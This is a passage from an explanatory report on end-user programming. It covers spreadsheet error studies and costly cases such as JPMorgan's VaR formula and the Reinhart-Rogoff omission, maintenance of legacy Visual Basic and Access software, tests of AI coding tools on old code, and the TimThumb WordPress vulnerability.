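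Most of the 25 spreadsheet developers in Powell and colleagues' second study did no testing as such. They most often cited time pressure as the reason they didn't build better spreadsheets. Most of them could see at once that a formula was wrong when somebody pointed to it, so they rarely lacked the knowledge to get it right. A careful second look might have caught many of these errors, while another course in Excel would probably have prevented few of them.

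### What inspection and testing achieved

The most common check is to see whether the results seem reasonable, as Jeremy did with his business plans. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the popular but ineffective cold remedy. Displaying the formulas may not help either. In one experiment that Powell and colleagues describe, people found about half the planted errors whether or not they could see the formulas.

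Inspecting every formula in turn works better, especially in a group. When Panko tested this method, people working alone found 63 per cent of the errors and teams of three found 83 per cent. If each member had missed errors independently, a team would have found about 95 per cent, so some errors were evidently hard for everyone to find. If the error rate starts at 3.9 per cent, a team that finds and corrects 83 per cent of the errors reduces it to about 0.7 per cent. By the formula above, a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas would still have about an even chance of containing an error.

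Inspection is also slow. Software inspectors do best at no more than 100 lines an hour, and they tire after about an hour. At 100 formulas an hour, the median Enron workbook, with 14 formulas, would take under ten minutes, but the largest, with 6,862, would take each member of the team almost 70 hours. Panko thinks spreadsheet developers will probably need to spend 20 to 40 per cent of their resources on testing, but developers typically thought a figure like that was crazy when he suggested it.

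Building a spreadsheet in a group may also prevent errors. The groups of three in the slow-cooker experiment did far better than the individuals, but there were only 15 groups. An earlier experiment in Panko's collection found much less benefit. In that experiment, 79 per cent of the spreadsheets built by individuals were wrong, compared with 78 per cent of those built by pairs and 64 per cent of those built by groups of four.

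Design advice moderately reduced errors in another experiment. Students given advice on layout, simpler formulas or testing made 4.2 to 4.6 errors on average, compared with 6.4 for those given none. Another specific problem occurs when a user types a number over a formula and the next user gets a stale answer. A survey at an Australian mining company found overwritten formulas in about 30 per cent of its spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents this, but at most half of all spreadsheets had that protection.

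Researchers disagree about how well auditing software finds spreadsheet errors. In an experiment that Panko cites, it caught only 27 per cent of planted errors. Powell and colleagues found one of their tools highly effective, although its automatic tests missed 64 per cent of the wrong cells that the audit identified, and 90 per cent of the warnings were false alarms. The tool's other main feature was a map of each sheet showing which formulas were copies of others. The auditors found 44 per cent of the mistakes by looking for breaks in the pattern on these maps. They used the maps before reading the remaining formulas, so the 44 per cent includes some mistakes that they would also have found by reading.

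The treasurer's missing dollar signs show why both features are useful. The map would look normal, since all the formulas are copies of the first. But the copies refer to empty cells below the fee, and the software tests for that. In the audit, 90 per cent of the cells that failed this test contained a wrong reference.

Researchers in end-user software engineering have tried to make testing part of ordinary spreadsheet work. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* reports a 2003 experiment by Burnett and others in which a testing method improved the accuracy of participants' spreadsheets, but it doesn't say by how much. Such methods are hard to put into practice because they require extra effort from people who already feel sure their work is right.

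AI systems that write formulas have renewed interest in testing. Thorne and Sarkar (2025), in *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models*, propose that users write down some examples with the right answers before they ask for a formula, a practice professional programmers call test-driven development. For a shop that takes 5 per cent off orders from £100 and 10 per cent off from £500, the examples would include £499.99, which should come to £474.99, and £500, which should come to £450. The user gives these to the AI with the request and can then check the formula against them.

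Thorne and Sarkar cite a 2024 study in which adding test cases to the request raised AI systems' success rate on programming benchmarks. They had not yet run an experiment on their own proposal. Their planned experiment would have computing students write a to-do list program in Python, so it would be weak evidence about accountants using Excel. Their paper includes formulas from ChatGPT as illustrations, and one of them, for compound interest, is wrong. According to the list of examples, it should return "Invalid input" when the starting sum is zero, but it rejects only negative sums and returns zero.

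Anyone who ran that test would notice the mismatch and then have to decide whether the formula or the example was wrong. Tests also depend on what their writer thinks to check. If the treasurer tests only the first member's row, the formula without dollar signs passes. Someone who forgets the half-price student rate when describing the club's fees will probably forget to test for it too.

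## What did the errors cost?

Many spreadsheet errors did no harm, like those in Powell and colleagues' second study that changed no result. The famous errors came before a large loss, a wrong published figure or a danger to the public. Working out how much harm such an error did means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the spreadsheet had been right. This is often difficult, because people had usually made other mistakes or might have made the same decision anyway.

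### A risk limit at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Its trader Bruno Iksil had made bets so big that they moved markets and earned him the nickname "the London Whale". The bank limited such bets partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in fairly normal conditions. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business school case study, Iksil's office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January the office changed to a new VaR model, and the measured risk immediately appeared to fall by half.

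The new model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes this description from the bank's own report on the loss. Reviewers later found a mistake in a formula that measured how much certain rates had changed. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum.

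Suppose a rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent. The change is 2 and the average is 5, so the relative change should be 40 per cent. Dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20 per cent. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every change was calculated at half its proper size and the market looked calmer than it was. This formula may not be the only reason the VaR halved, because the new model may have differed from the old one in other ways that also lowered the figure.

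*The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post that quotes the same report, describes the modeller as a mathematician who had worked for a company that built analytical models. The bank's model review group noticed the copying and pasting but still approved the model. The group said that someone should automate the process, and nobody did.

At most, the spreadsheet removed one warning while the bets grew. Iksil, his colleagues and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures and limits that quarter, so a correct VaR figure might not have stopped them. The evidence doesn't show whether the formula caused almost none of the $6.2 billion loss or a large part of it. The bank went back to its previous model and then switched again. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model since the start of 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale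 Loss* (2013).

### Five missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a short paper on public debt and growth. In one of its results, advanced economies grew by about 3 to 4 per cent a year when their debt was below 90 per cent of GDP (a year's national output), and shrank by 0.1 per cent a year when it was above that level.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin, three economists at the University of Massachusetts, could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the data the pair had posted online, so they asked for the working spreadsheet and received it in April 2013. Their paper, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), reports that a formula averaged lines 30 to 44 and left out lines 45 to 49, which contained Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They calculated that the highly indebted countries had grown by 2.2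 per cent a year.

The missing lines explain only a small part of the difference. Reinhart and Rogoff also left out some years after the Second World War for three countries, and they gave every country equal weight, however many years its debt was above 90 per cent of GDP. New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6 per cent in 1951, the only year of high debt they included for that country, and that year counted as much as 19 years of British growth. The table shows how the missing lines changed the average under each combination of these choices.

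| Average growth with debt above 90 per cent of GDP | All lines included | Five lines missing |
|---|---|---|
| All years, each year weighted equally | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Some post-war years left out | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Each country weighted equally | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Both of these choices | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Someone had also copied New Zealand's figure as −7.9 instead of −7.6, which moved the last result from 0.0 to −0.1. So the spreadsheet formula lowered the average by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, out of a total difference of 2.3. Belgium was the only country the formula removed from the published figure. Austria and Denmark never had such high debts, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the relevant years for Australia and Canada.

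In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) admits the error, calls its effect minor and defends equal weighting as normal practice. He adds that the 2010 paper gave three other estimates, all close to the corrected one, and that a longer 2012 paper put average growth at 2.3 per cent.

Any harm would have come from how governments used the result. Herndon and colleagues point out that the paper was the only evidence on debt and growth in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013, and that the British chancellor, George Osborne, often cited the research. Rogoff replies that the paper never mentions austerity and that he and Reinhart had argued for writing off some countries' debts. Politicians may also have cited the paper to support spending cuts they already wanted. Neither side identifies a budget that would have been different if the figure had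 been 0.3 instead of −0.1.

Reinhart and Rogoff were economists who wrote formulas for their own research, which makes them end-user programmers in Ko and colleagues' sense. The error lasted three years partly because outsiders could not see the formulas. The 2010 paper appeared in a conference volume that did not require contributors to publish even their data.

### Test results that never arrived

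In October 2020 Public Health England, the agency that collected Covid-19 test results, announced that 15,841 positive cases were missing from its daily figures for the previous week or so. According to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), everyone affected had received their result as normal, and those who tested positive had been told to isolate. But the cases had not reached the contact tracing system either, so contact tracers had not warned the people whom those who tested positive had recently met.

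Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, blame XLS, an old Excel file format that holds only 65,536 rows. The format that replaced it in 2007 holds more than a million. Each test result reportedly took up several rows, so a file could fill up with far fewer than 65,536 people. Officials denied that the old format was the cause and said some Excel files had failed to upload because they exceeded a size threshold. In both accounts, an automated process hit a limit as testing increased, and about a week passed before anyone noticed. Neither account names the people who built the process, but specialists probably did, since it was part of a national data system.

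Two estimates of the harm differ widely. For one, Fetzer and Graeber compared parts of England where many cases had gone missing with parts where few had. They estimated that the delay led to between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths, but advised against taking these figures at face value.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, followed individual people instead. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Contact tracing took six days from the test for the delayed cases and three for the others. They then looked at the contacts of people whom the original cases had infected. Among those contacts who lived in a different household from the person who exposed them, 7.9 per cent caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9 per cent in the other. There was no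 clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

The second estimate is more convincing. Of the 34,047 people whom the delayed cases named as contacts, ten died within 28 days of a positive test. None of the 6,045 contacts at the next step did. Almost all of the 1,500 deaths would therefore have to be among people further down the chain or contacts whom nobody reported. Findlater and colleagues also note that infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others, which could distort a comparison between areas. They add that Fetzer and Graeber counted the affected cases by different dates.

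This study could have missed a small difference in deaths because so few people died, and tracers reached only about half of the contacts in each group. Most of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency and were assessing its predecessor, Public Health England. A review commissioned by the UK Health Security Agency, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025), rated the study as high quality.

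If the cost was small, one reason is that contact tracing achieved little even when the data arrived. Fetzer and Graeber quote an official assessment, from the week before the failure began, that the system was having only "a marginal impact on transmission". As an immediate fix, the agency split large files into smaller ones. It had already ordered a replacement for the whole system.

### Genes that turned into dates

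Biologists often keep lists of genes in Excel. If someone types or pastes in SEPT1, the name of a human gene, Excel converts it to the date September 1. The user may not notice one changed cell among thousands. The original name can be impossible to recover, because two different genes, MARC1 and MARCH1, both become March 1.

Biologists have known about gene name errors in Excel since 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reported them in 704 of 3,597 papers (19.6 per cent) with gene lists in Excel files, across 18 journals. That study received a lot of attention in 2016, and Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, tested whether the publicity had helped. They found errors in 30.9 per cent of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020. The yearly rate was 30.1 per cent in 2014 and 31.4 per cent in 2020, so the publicity had made no visible difference.

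The second study covered many more journals and also searched for five-digit numbers, so the rise from 19.6 to 30.9 per cent doesn't mean that biologists had become more careless. These numbers appear because Excel stores a date as a count of days from the beginning of 1900. A user who sees 1 September 2020 in a column of genes and changes the format to "number" gets 44075. About a sixth of the affected files that the researchers checked for this error had it. Other errors depended on the user's language. The gene AGO2 became 2 August, probably on computers set to Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, in which the month is "agosto".

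The harm seems modest. The percentages count papers with at least one damaged name in a supplementary file, not papers with wrong conclusions, and some scientists argue that the errors rarely affect a conclusion. But if Excel has changed SEPT1 to a date, later researchers who search the file for that name won't find it, and the error can spread to databases. Abeysooriya and colleagues see the errors mainly as a sign that scientists rely too much on spreadsheets for large data sets, and they divide the blame among authors, reviewers, journals and software companies. At the time, Excel users could protect a column by formatting it as text before filling it, but they couldn't turn the conversion off.

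In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it was changing the most vulnerable names, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. This protects new data that use the new names, but not old files or data on species whose genes still have names like the old ones. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names, from 104 species and other groups, that Excel would convert.

There is little evidence on how well the renaming worked. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing the names, found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names (34.6 per cent) that journals published in June 2022. The sample is small, and the journals were chosen with the help of a website that tracks these errors, so the figure can't show whether the problem had grown. It does suggest that renaming had not ended the problem within two years. In October 2023 Microsoft added a setting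 that lets Excel users turn the conversion off. The conversion stays on by default, so the setting mainly helps people who already know about the problem.

### A worksheet nobody could see

In August 2023 a member of the public asked the Police Service of Northern Ireland how many officers it had at each rank. Staff downloaded personnel records into an Excel file, counted them on additional worksheets, and then deleted every worksheet they could see, but missed a hidden one that contained the original list. They sent the file to a public website, where it revealed the surname, initials, rank or grade and place of work of all 9,483 officers and staff.

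The list was online for more than two hours. Armed groups have attacked police officers in Northern Ireland for decades, and some officers don't even tell their friends what they do. Within a week the chief constable said dissident republicans, who oppose the peace settlement, had the list.

Here the file itself caused the harm. The police would have answered the request in any case, but no one had decided to publish the names, and a plain table of the totals would have been safe. Poor checking also played a part, since several people handled the file before its release and missed the mistake. The staff were doing office work and had hardly written a program. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator fined the police £750,000, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. Neither figure includes the harm to officers, such as having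 to move house.

### Rules for companies and banks

After Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of US-listed companies to report each year on their controls over financial reporting. Spreadsheets that fed the published accounts now needed controls too, such as a record of changes, limits on who could edit them and a check by a second person. Nobody has a clear before-and-after measure of the Act's effect. Powell and colleagues found error-prone tax workbooks at a large financial firm several years after the Act, but they weren't testing the law and didn't report whether it covered those workbooks.

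In guidance issued in April 2011, American bank regulators asked banks to have people who had not built a model check it, and to keep checking it while it was in use. Nine months later, JPMorgan adopted its new VaR model. The bank's reviewers spotted the hand-copying but approved the model before anyone had fixed that problem. Requiring a review can't do much if the people who want the model can put off the repairs.

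In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, said that a bank relying on spreadsheets or desktop databases for its risk figures should have a policy to control them. The insurer Wesleyan's search for every application that its IT department didn't support shows how much work such a policy involves. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these policies reduce losses, because regulators ask firms to have controls but don't ask them to publish the errors that the controls catch. Researchers have published counts from before and after a warning for only one of these problems, errors in gene names, and the warning did not reduce them.

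### Why a list of disasters gives no rate of loss

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, made up of researchers and practitioners, keeps a public list of spreadsheet "horror stories". Journalists often cite such lists as evidence that spreadsheets are dangerous. The lists show how errors happen, but they can't be used to calculate the average loss per spreadsheet, because nobody knows the total loss or the number of spreadsheets in use.

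The cases on record are also far from typical. The public learned about the errors at JPMorgan and Public Health England because the consequences were too big to hide, and about Reinhart and Rogoff's because three other economists obtained the file. A small firm that underprices a contract because of a bad formula may never find out, and has no reason to tell anyone if it does. The lists therefore miss many losses, but they also leave out every spreadsheet that worked and every error that a colleague caught in time.

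Even the total for the known cases depends on judgement. Counting all of JPMorgan's $6.2 billion loss as a spreadsheet loss, rather than none of it, adds more to the total than 60,000 errors of $100,000 each would.

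## Who kept the software running after its author or vendor moved on?

A program that works well can still end up with nobody able to maintain it. Sometimes its author leaves, and a successor inherits a workbook or database with no documentation, tests or record of changes. The vendor can also change or withdraw the tool while the author is still there.

### When the author leaves

Analysts at Robeco, a Dutch asset management company, had problems when a spreadsheet passed from one employee to another. *Breviz* (2011), which describes a tool for diagramming data flow in a workbook, reports that only a third of the spreadsheets contained any documentation. Nearly a third of the scientists surveyed in *A Pilot Study Exploring Spreadsheet Risk in Scientific Research* (2017) did not document their spreadsheets at all, and nearly half used cell comments, which can explain a single formula but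 not how the sheets fit together.

Interviews suggest why people write so little down. Most of the people in *Somewhere Around That Number* (2019) built their spreadsheets alone. One thought that a colleague would find it easiest "to make a new spreadsheet doing it your own way". Another was happy to share results but didn't trust anyone else not to break the spreadsheet. In *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025), people tended to assume that most colleagues already understood spreadsheets, so they had little reason to explain anything. *A Maintainability Checklist for Spreadsheets* (2014) describes a common result, a spreadsheet that only one employee can work with.

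Suppose the club's treasurer moves away and a successor has to raise the student fee from $15 to $20. The adult fee is in cell F1, but the old treasurer typed 15 directly into the formulas for six students. A search for 15 finds those six formulas and a seventh, for an adult who joined halfway through the year and paid half price. The workbook has no note explaining this.

The successor then has to find out what else uses these figures. Excel can list the workbooks that this one reads from, but not the ones that read from it, such as the secretary's list for sending reminders. After changing the fee, the successor has nothing to check the new total against. The total should change with the fee, so a wrong total looks as plausible as a right one. If someone finds a mistake in June, the successor can go back only to copies that somebody happened to keep.

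Rules can be even harder to find in a database. *Semantic Reverse Engineering Legacy Software Applications with ChatGPT, Gemini AI, and Claude* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an Access database of royal family trees in which two people can't rule the same country at once unless they were married or were parent and child. When someone edits a recorded marriage, part of the VBA code for this rule checks whether the original husband and wife ruled the same country at the same time. If they did, and neither was the other's parent, the code cancels the edit, because without the marriage their joint reign would break the rule.

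Someone who saw only this code could easily think it stops joint rulers from marrying, which is nearly the opposite of its purpose. A successor who deleted it, believing it was a bug, would see no immediate harm, but months later a user could change the husband in one of these marriages and leave two unrelated people on the same throne. The rule also needs checks wherever users edit reigns or parents, so a successor would have to find all of those places to change it.

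Access can print a description of a database, but this doesn't solve the problem. For another of the researchers' systems, the description of 342 forms ran to 6,255 pages. About 12 pages per form typically listed the properties of its buttons and boxes, which don't explain why a rule exists.

### What changed in Visual Basic .NET

In 2002 Microsoft replaced Visual Basic 6 with Visual Basic .NET, which ran on the .NET Framework, Microsoft's new foundation for Windows and web programs. Microsoft's *Preparing Your Visual Basic 6.0 Applications for the Upgrade* (2000) explains that the company could have adapted the old product to the framework but chose to rebuild it from scratch. It wanted Visual Basic programs to work closely with programs in C# and C++, and to have features that customers had asked for. To do this, it removed or changed parts of the language that old programs used.

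The treasurer's Visual Basic program puts the amount owing in `lblOwing.Caption`. In Visual Basic .NET a label has a `Text` property instead of `Caption`. Microsoft supplied an upgrade wizard, a program that converted old code, and it would have made this change automatically. But Visual Basic 6 also let people write:

```
Dim o As Object
Set o = lblOwing
o.Caption = "Nothing owed"
```

Here `o` could be any kind of object. The wizard can't determine that it will be a label, so it leaves `Caption` unchanged. The converted program still compiles, but stops with an error only when someone first uses that part of it.

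Other changes could produce a wrong answer with no error. In Visual Basic 6 the treasurer could declare a list of debts as `debts(1 To 40)`, with one place for each member. Lists in Visual Basic .NET always start at zero, so the wizard changes this to `debts(40)`, which has 41 places. If the members owe $820 in total, the sum is still right, but a program that divides it by the number of places to get the average now gives $20.00 instead of $20.50. The wizard inserts a warning there, which helps if the person running the wizard understands the program.

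Blank database fields also caused problems, because adding 1 to a blank gave a blank in Visual Basic 6 but an error in the new version. Programs that connected their forms to a database through either of two older methods could not move without further work. Microsoft advised their owners to rewrite those connections first or stay with Visual Basic 6.

An article on Microsoft's developer site reports that the wizard converted 96 per cent of the lines in five test programs, while a post on a Microsoft blog gives a rule of thumb that it would get people 60 to 70 per cent of the way. Both may be right, since the first figure is a share of the lines and the second seems to be a share of the work. In a 5,000-line program, the remaining 4 per cent is 200 lines, and a person has to work out what the author meant by them.

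### The petition of 2005

Microsoft planned to end free support for Visual Basic 6 on 31 March 2005. That month a group of its "Most Valuable Professionals", outside experts whom Microsoft honours for helping other users, started a petition for an updated version, which they called VB.COM. They wanted it to keep the same keywords and syntax and to be included alongside the new language in Microsoft's programming software (Taft, 2005, *Microsoft MVPs Say They Want Old VB Back*). More than 100 of the experts had signed by 9 March. Eight days later, 225 of them and nearly 2,500 other developers had signed (Taft, 2005, *Developers Prolong Visual Basic Protest*).

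Jonathan Wood, one of the signatories, complained that some old statements compiled in the new version but produced different results. Joel Spolsky, who had helped design VBA for Excel at Microsoft, said that customers had trillions of lines of old code. Another critic said billions, so both figures were evidently guesses.

Other developers defended the decision. Richard Tallent thought the new language was well designed and that Microsoft's mistake was to oversell the automatic upgrade. Andrew Brust sympathised with the petitioners but said the old product could not compete with Java's tools for large business systems, which was a serious weakness for a bank but a minor one for a club treasurer.

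The people with the most to lose may not have signed the VB6 petition. In a letter in Visual Studio Magazine's *VB6 Petition Sparks Controversy* (2005), a small software vendor wrote that most Visual Basic users the vendor knew were "small-time" developers who used it to solve a problem. The vendor's own product sold in low volumes, and every change of tools took time and money and possibly reduced sales, with little benefit.

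In Microsoft's *An Open Letter to the Community*, the product manager, Jay Roxe, replied that many customers had reached the limits of the old language, and pointed out that support would continue but was moving from free to paid. *Web Site Aims at VB 6 Holdouts*, an April 2005 analyst's report from Directions on Microsoft, found that the company had not changed its support policy or its plans.

Microsoft stopped supporting the Visual Basic 6 editor, where people write and change programs, on 8 April 2008. It still supports the runtime, which finished programs need to run. Its *Support Statement for Visual Basic 6.0 on Windows* promises that existing programs will keep working on every version of Windows the company supports, now including Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. However, Microsoft will fix only serious faults and critical security problems, and it doesn't cover components from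 other companies. If the company that sold a component has closed, nobody will repair it, much as with abandoned WordPress plugins.

A Visual Basic 6 program from 1998 will probably still open on a new PC, but changing it requires an editor that has been unsupported for 18 years. Many people have evidently wanted that editor. In 2014 a commenter on Microsoft's *Support Statement for Visual Basic 6.0 on Windows 8* reported that a guide to installing it on Windows 7 had been viewed more than 394,000 times. Another commenter, a Visual Basic 6 programmer, wrote in 2012 that the job supported their whole family.

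### HyperCard, macros and VBScript

Apple stopped selling HyperCard in 2004 without ever making a version for Mac OS X, the operating system it had introduced three years earlier. People could still open their HyperCard stacks in Classic, a part of Mac OS X that ran older software. But the Macs with Intel processors that Apple sold from 2006 could not run Classic, and Apple dropped it from new versions of Mac OS X in 2007. After that, a doctor with patient notes in a HyperCard stack needed an old Mac or an emulator, a program that imitates one.

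Microsoft's 2022 change to macros was much milder. Criminals had long used macros in e-mailed Office files to install harmful software, and a user could set one off by clicking a button marked "Enable Content". In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office for Windows would block macros in files from the internet by default. It paused the change in July after complaints, then resumed it later that month. The macros still work, but someone who downloads a workbook that a former colleague wrote first has to unblock it in the file's properties in Windows, or have an administrator mark its source as trusted. A user who doesn't know this may think the workbook is broken.

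Microsoft is still removing VBScript, a small scripting language it introduced in 1996 and included in Windows. VBScript is separate from VBA, but some VBA programs rely on it, either by running a VBScript file or by using its tool for matching patterns in text, for example to check that a membership number has two letters and four digits.

Visual Studio Magazine (2024) reported Microsoft's original plan to remove VBScript from Windows in three stages. In the first, which applies now, VBScript is on by default. In the second, it will be off unless someone turns it on, and in the third, new versions of Windows will not include it. Microsoft's *Prepare your VBA projects for VBScript deprecation in Windows* (2025) put the second stage in about 2026 or 2027, and a list of changes from Ohio State University (2026) gives August 2027. The third stage still has no date.

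The pattern-matching tool is the easier problem for VBA users because Microsoft has built a replacement into Office from version 2508 onwards, and many old macros will use it without changes. Macros that run separate VBScript files will stop working at the third stage. Microsoft advises people to test their projects with VBScript switched off, but someone who inherited a macro may not know that it uses VBScript.

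Professionals have the same difficulty. In June 2026 a member of Microsoft's user forum listed parts of Windows and Office that still used VBScript, including the scripts that activate a licence (Karl-WE, 2026, *Windows Insiders*). An installer for AMD's drivers failed without VBScript. Windows now logs an event whenever a program uses VBScript, so a company's IT department can search for these cases, but a small office probably won't look until something stops working.

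### Leave it, wrap it, rewrite it or replace it

Software that people still use after 25 years must have met a need. Karl Peterson, who had backed the petition, makes this case in *Microsoft's VB6 Support Strategy?*, a Visual Studio Magazine column from about 2009. He quotes a Microsoft manager who said several million developers still used the old version. The main reason the manager had heard for not moving to .NET was the lack of a business need. Peterson called Visual Basic 6 "the COBOL of the 2020s", after the 1959 business language that many banks still depend on.

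The manager's second reason was that moving might be too hard. People keep a program running whether they are satisfied with it or stuck with it, so its age isn't enough to tell which is true. How often the program has to change matters more. A unit converter can stay as it is for decades, but a tax calculator needs new rates every year and becomes a liability once nobody dares to edit it.

Leaving a program alone costs nothing at first, but ITPro Today's *Migration Confrontation* recommends it only if the program already does everything its users need, seldom needs maintenance and won't have to run on future versions of Windows. Microsoft's promise has since made the last condition less important.

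Wrapping means keeping the old program and adding new parts around it. A Visual Basic 6 program can call .NET code through a layer that makes the new code look like an old component, so the treasurer's program could gain a modern way to send e-mail. Microsoft's *Upgrading Visual Basic 6.0 Applications to Visual Basic .NET* (2005) says that owners can keep parts of a program in the old language indefinitely if they are too costly to convert. With Access, an organisation can move the tables to a database server and keep the forms. In either case, somebody has to understand both the old and new systems.

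Converting the whole program is expensive. ITPro Today, drawing on an estimate from the research firm Gartner, puts the cost at less than a dollar a line, or up to $5,000 for 5,000 lines and $1 million for a million. Rewriting from scratch keeps the organisation's knowledge of the problem but none of the code. Buying a replacement avoids programming, but the organisation may have to give up the special rules that led someone to build the program.

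### Can AI take over the old code?

AI coding agents make conversion far cheaper. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code on a Visual Basic 6 system for managing shopping malls that had been in use for more than 20 years. Professionals maintain this system, but it has the same kinds of forms and event procedures as end-user software. Alves, the engineer responsible for it, first went through the code of 12 features and listed 331 business rules and database operations. Claude Code then converted each feature to C# from a single prompt, without human help.

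The agent took 59 minutes in all and cost $50.29, or roughly a seventh of a cent per line for about 36,000 lines of old code. It reproduced 70 per cent of the rules and operations correctly.

| Complexity of the feature | Features | Correctly reproduced | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |

In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out; only the other six were wrong code. In the old system, for example, saving a large purchase request sent an e-mail to the managers who had to approve it, and the request waited until they did. The new version saved the request and never contacted them. A user trying out the new version would see the request appear on the screen and might well think it worked.

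The agent did best when the rules were kept together in their own files and worst when they were scattered among the forms. This is bad news for amateurs' programs, because Visual Basic encouraged people to double-click a button and write the code right there. But most of those programs are much smaller than a shopping mall's purchasing system. The agent also made just one attempt at each feature, in April 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Alves and colleagues expect that feedback from a person between attempts would improve the results.

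AI tools don't always explain old code correctly. Mancas and Mancas gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude short, uncommented pieces of VBA from Access, and all three correctly worked out that a country's capital must be a city in that country. The researchers then tried the longer code about royal marriages, also removing its error message. All three tools made the mistake that a human successor might make, and said the code stops joint rulers from marrying. When the researchers corrected them, ChatGPT and Claude fixed their explanations, but Gemini's was still wrong. The test was tiny, and the missing error message would probably have helped, but the researchers could correct the tools only because they already knew the answer.

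Alves could tell that 100 rules and operations were missing or wrong because he knew the system and had listed them all beforehand. Someone who inherits a program usually lacks that knowledge. *SODBench* (2025) proposes using Excel to record a user's actions as code and a language model to turn the code into a written description. The description would tell a successor what the author did, though not necessarily why, and the author would have to start recording before leaving.

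When a program's author has already left, the old version may be the best guide. Alves also ran the old and new systems side by side and compared what each saved to the database. A successor can do the same as long as the old program still runs, which for Visual Basic 6 depends on Microsoft's promise. The comparison will reveal a missing approval step only if the successor thinks to enter a purchase large enough to need approval.

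## What happened when amateurs' plugins ran on strangers' websites?

A wrong formula in the treasurer's workbook misleads the club, and nobody outside the club profits from it. A mistake in a WordPress plugin can harm people who have never heard of its author, because any site owner can install the plugin and anyone on the internet can then send requests to it. Strangers also look for these mistakes on purpose, because a flaw that gives access to thousands of websites is worth money to criminals, who can write a program to try it on every site they find.

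W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026) reports that 41.9 per cent of all websites used WordPress on 21 May 2026. The same firm's *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content management systems* (2025) gives 21.0 per cent for January 2014 and 43.6 per cent for January 2025, so the share has recently fallen slightly. GravityKit, which sells plugins, reports 30.36 per cent for October 2026, using a public survey of about 8.5 million sites. The two surveys count different sets of sites, so the lower figure doesn't show that WordPress use fell between May and October.

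WordPress.org, the project's website, has a directory of free plugins. The Plugins Team, which reviews them, wrote in *Update on the status of the team* (2026) that nearly 3,000 plugins made up about 5 per cent of the directory, which implies a total of roughly 60,000.

### What a plugin can reach

When a site owner switches on a WordPress plugin, WordPress runs its PHP code as part of the site, with the same access as the site itself. The plugin can read and change posts, user accounts and the rest of the database, and often the files of other plugins too. WordPress has no equivalent of the permission system on a phone, where the owner must approve an app before it can read the address book.

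The treasurer's fee reminder needs only one number from each member's account, but WordPress doesn't limit it to that number. Suppose the club also installs a photo gallery plugin that somebody wrote as a hobby. If a flaw in the gallery lets an attacker run code, the attacker can read the members' debts and e-mail addresses, even though the gallery doesn't use them. Many flaws expose much less than this, or work only for someone who already has an account on the site.

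### TimThumb

TimThumb was a single PHP file that made smaller copies of images, such as the thumbnails beside headlines on a blog's front page. WordPress's own resizing functions were awkward, so many designers included TimThumb in their themes. It could also fetch an image from another website, shrink it and save the result in a folder called a cache.

Fetching files from anywhere would obviously have been dangerous, so TimThumb had a list of permitted sites. In simplified form, the check worked like this:

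```
$allowedSites = array( 'flickr.com', 'blogger.com', 'wordpress.com' );

foreach ( $allowedSites as $site ) {
    if ( strpos( $host, $site ) !== false ) {
        $isAllowed = true;
    }
}
```

The function `strpos` looks for one piece of text anywhere inside another. It finds "blogger.com" in the address `blogger.com`, as the author intended, but also in `blogger.com.badsite.example`. The end of a web address determines who controls it, so the owner of `badsite.example` can put any words in front of that name. An attacker could put a PHP program at such an address instead of a picture and ask TimThumb to fetch it.

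TimThumb saved the program in its cache, a folder that visitors to the site could reach. Most servers ran any PHP file requested from that folder, so the attacker only had to open the saved file's address in a browser.

Mark Maunder, who ran a web company, discovered this because someone had used it on him. In *Zero Day Vulnerability in many WordPress Themes*, he describes opening his blog on 1 August 2011 and hearing a voice congratulate him on being a winner. The page was loading hidden advertisements. He searched his site's code and databases for the advertiser's address and found nothing, because the attacker had disguised the inserted code as a long string of meaningless characters. After finding that code, he used a few errors in the server's log to trace the break-in to TimThumb, which had come with a theme he had bought for $30. The attacker had used it to install a control panel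 for browsing the server's files, including any that contained passwords.

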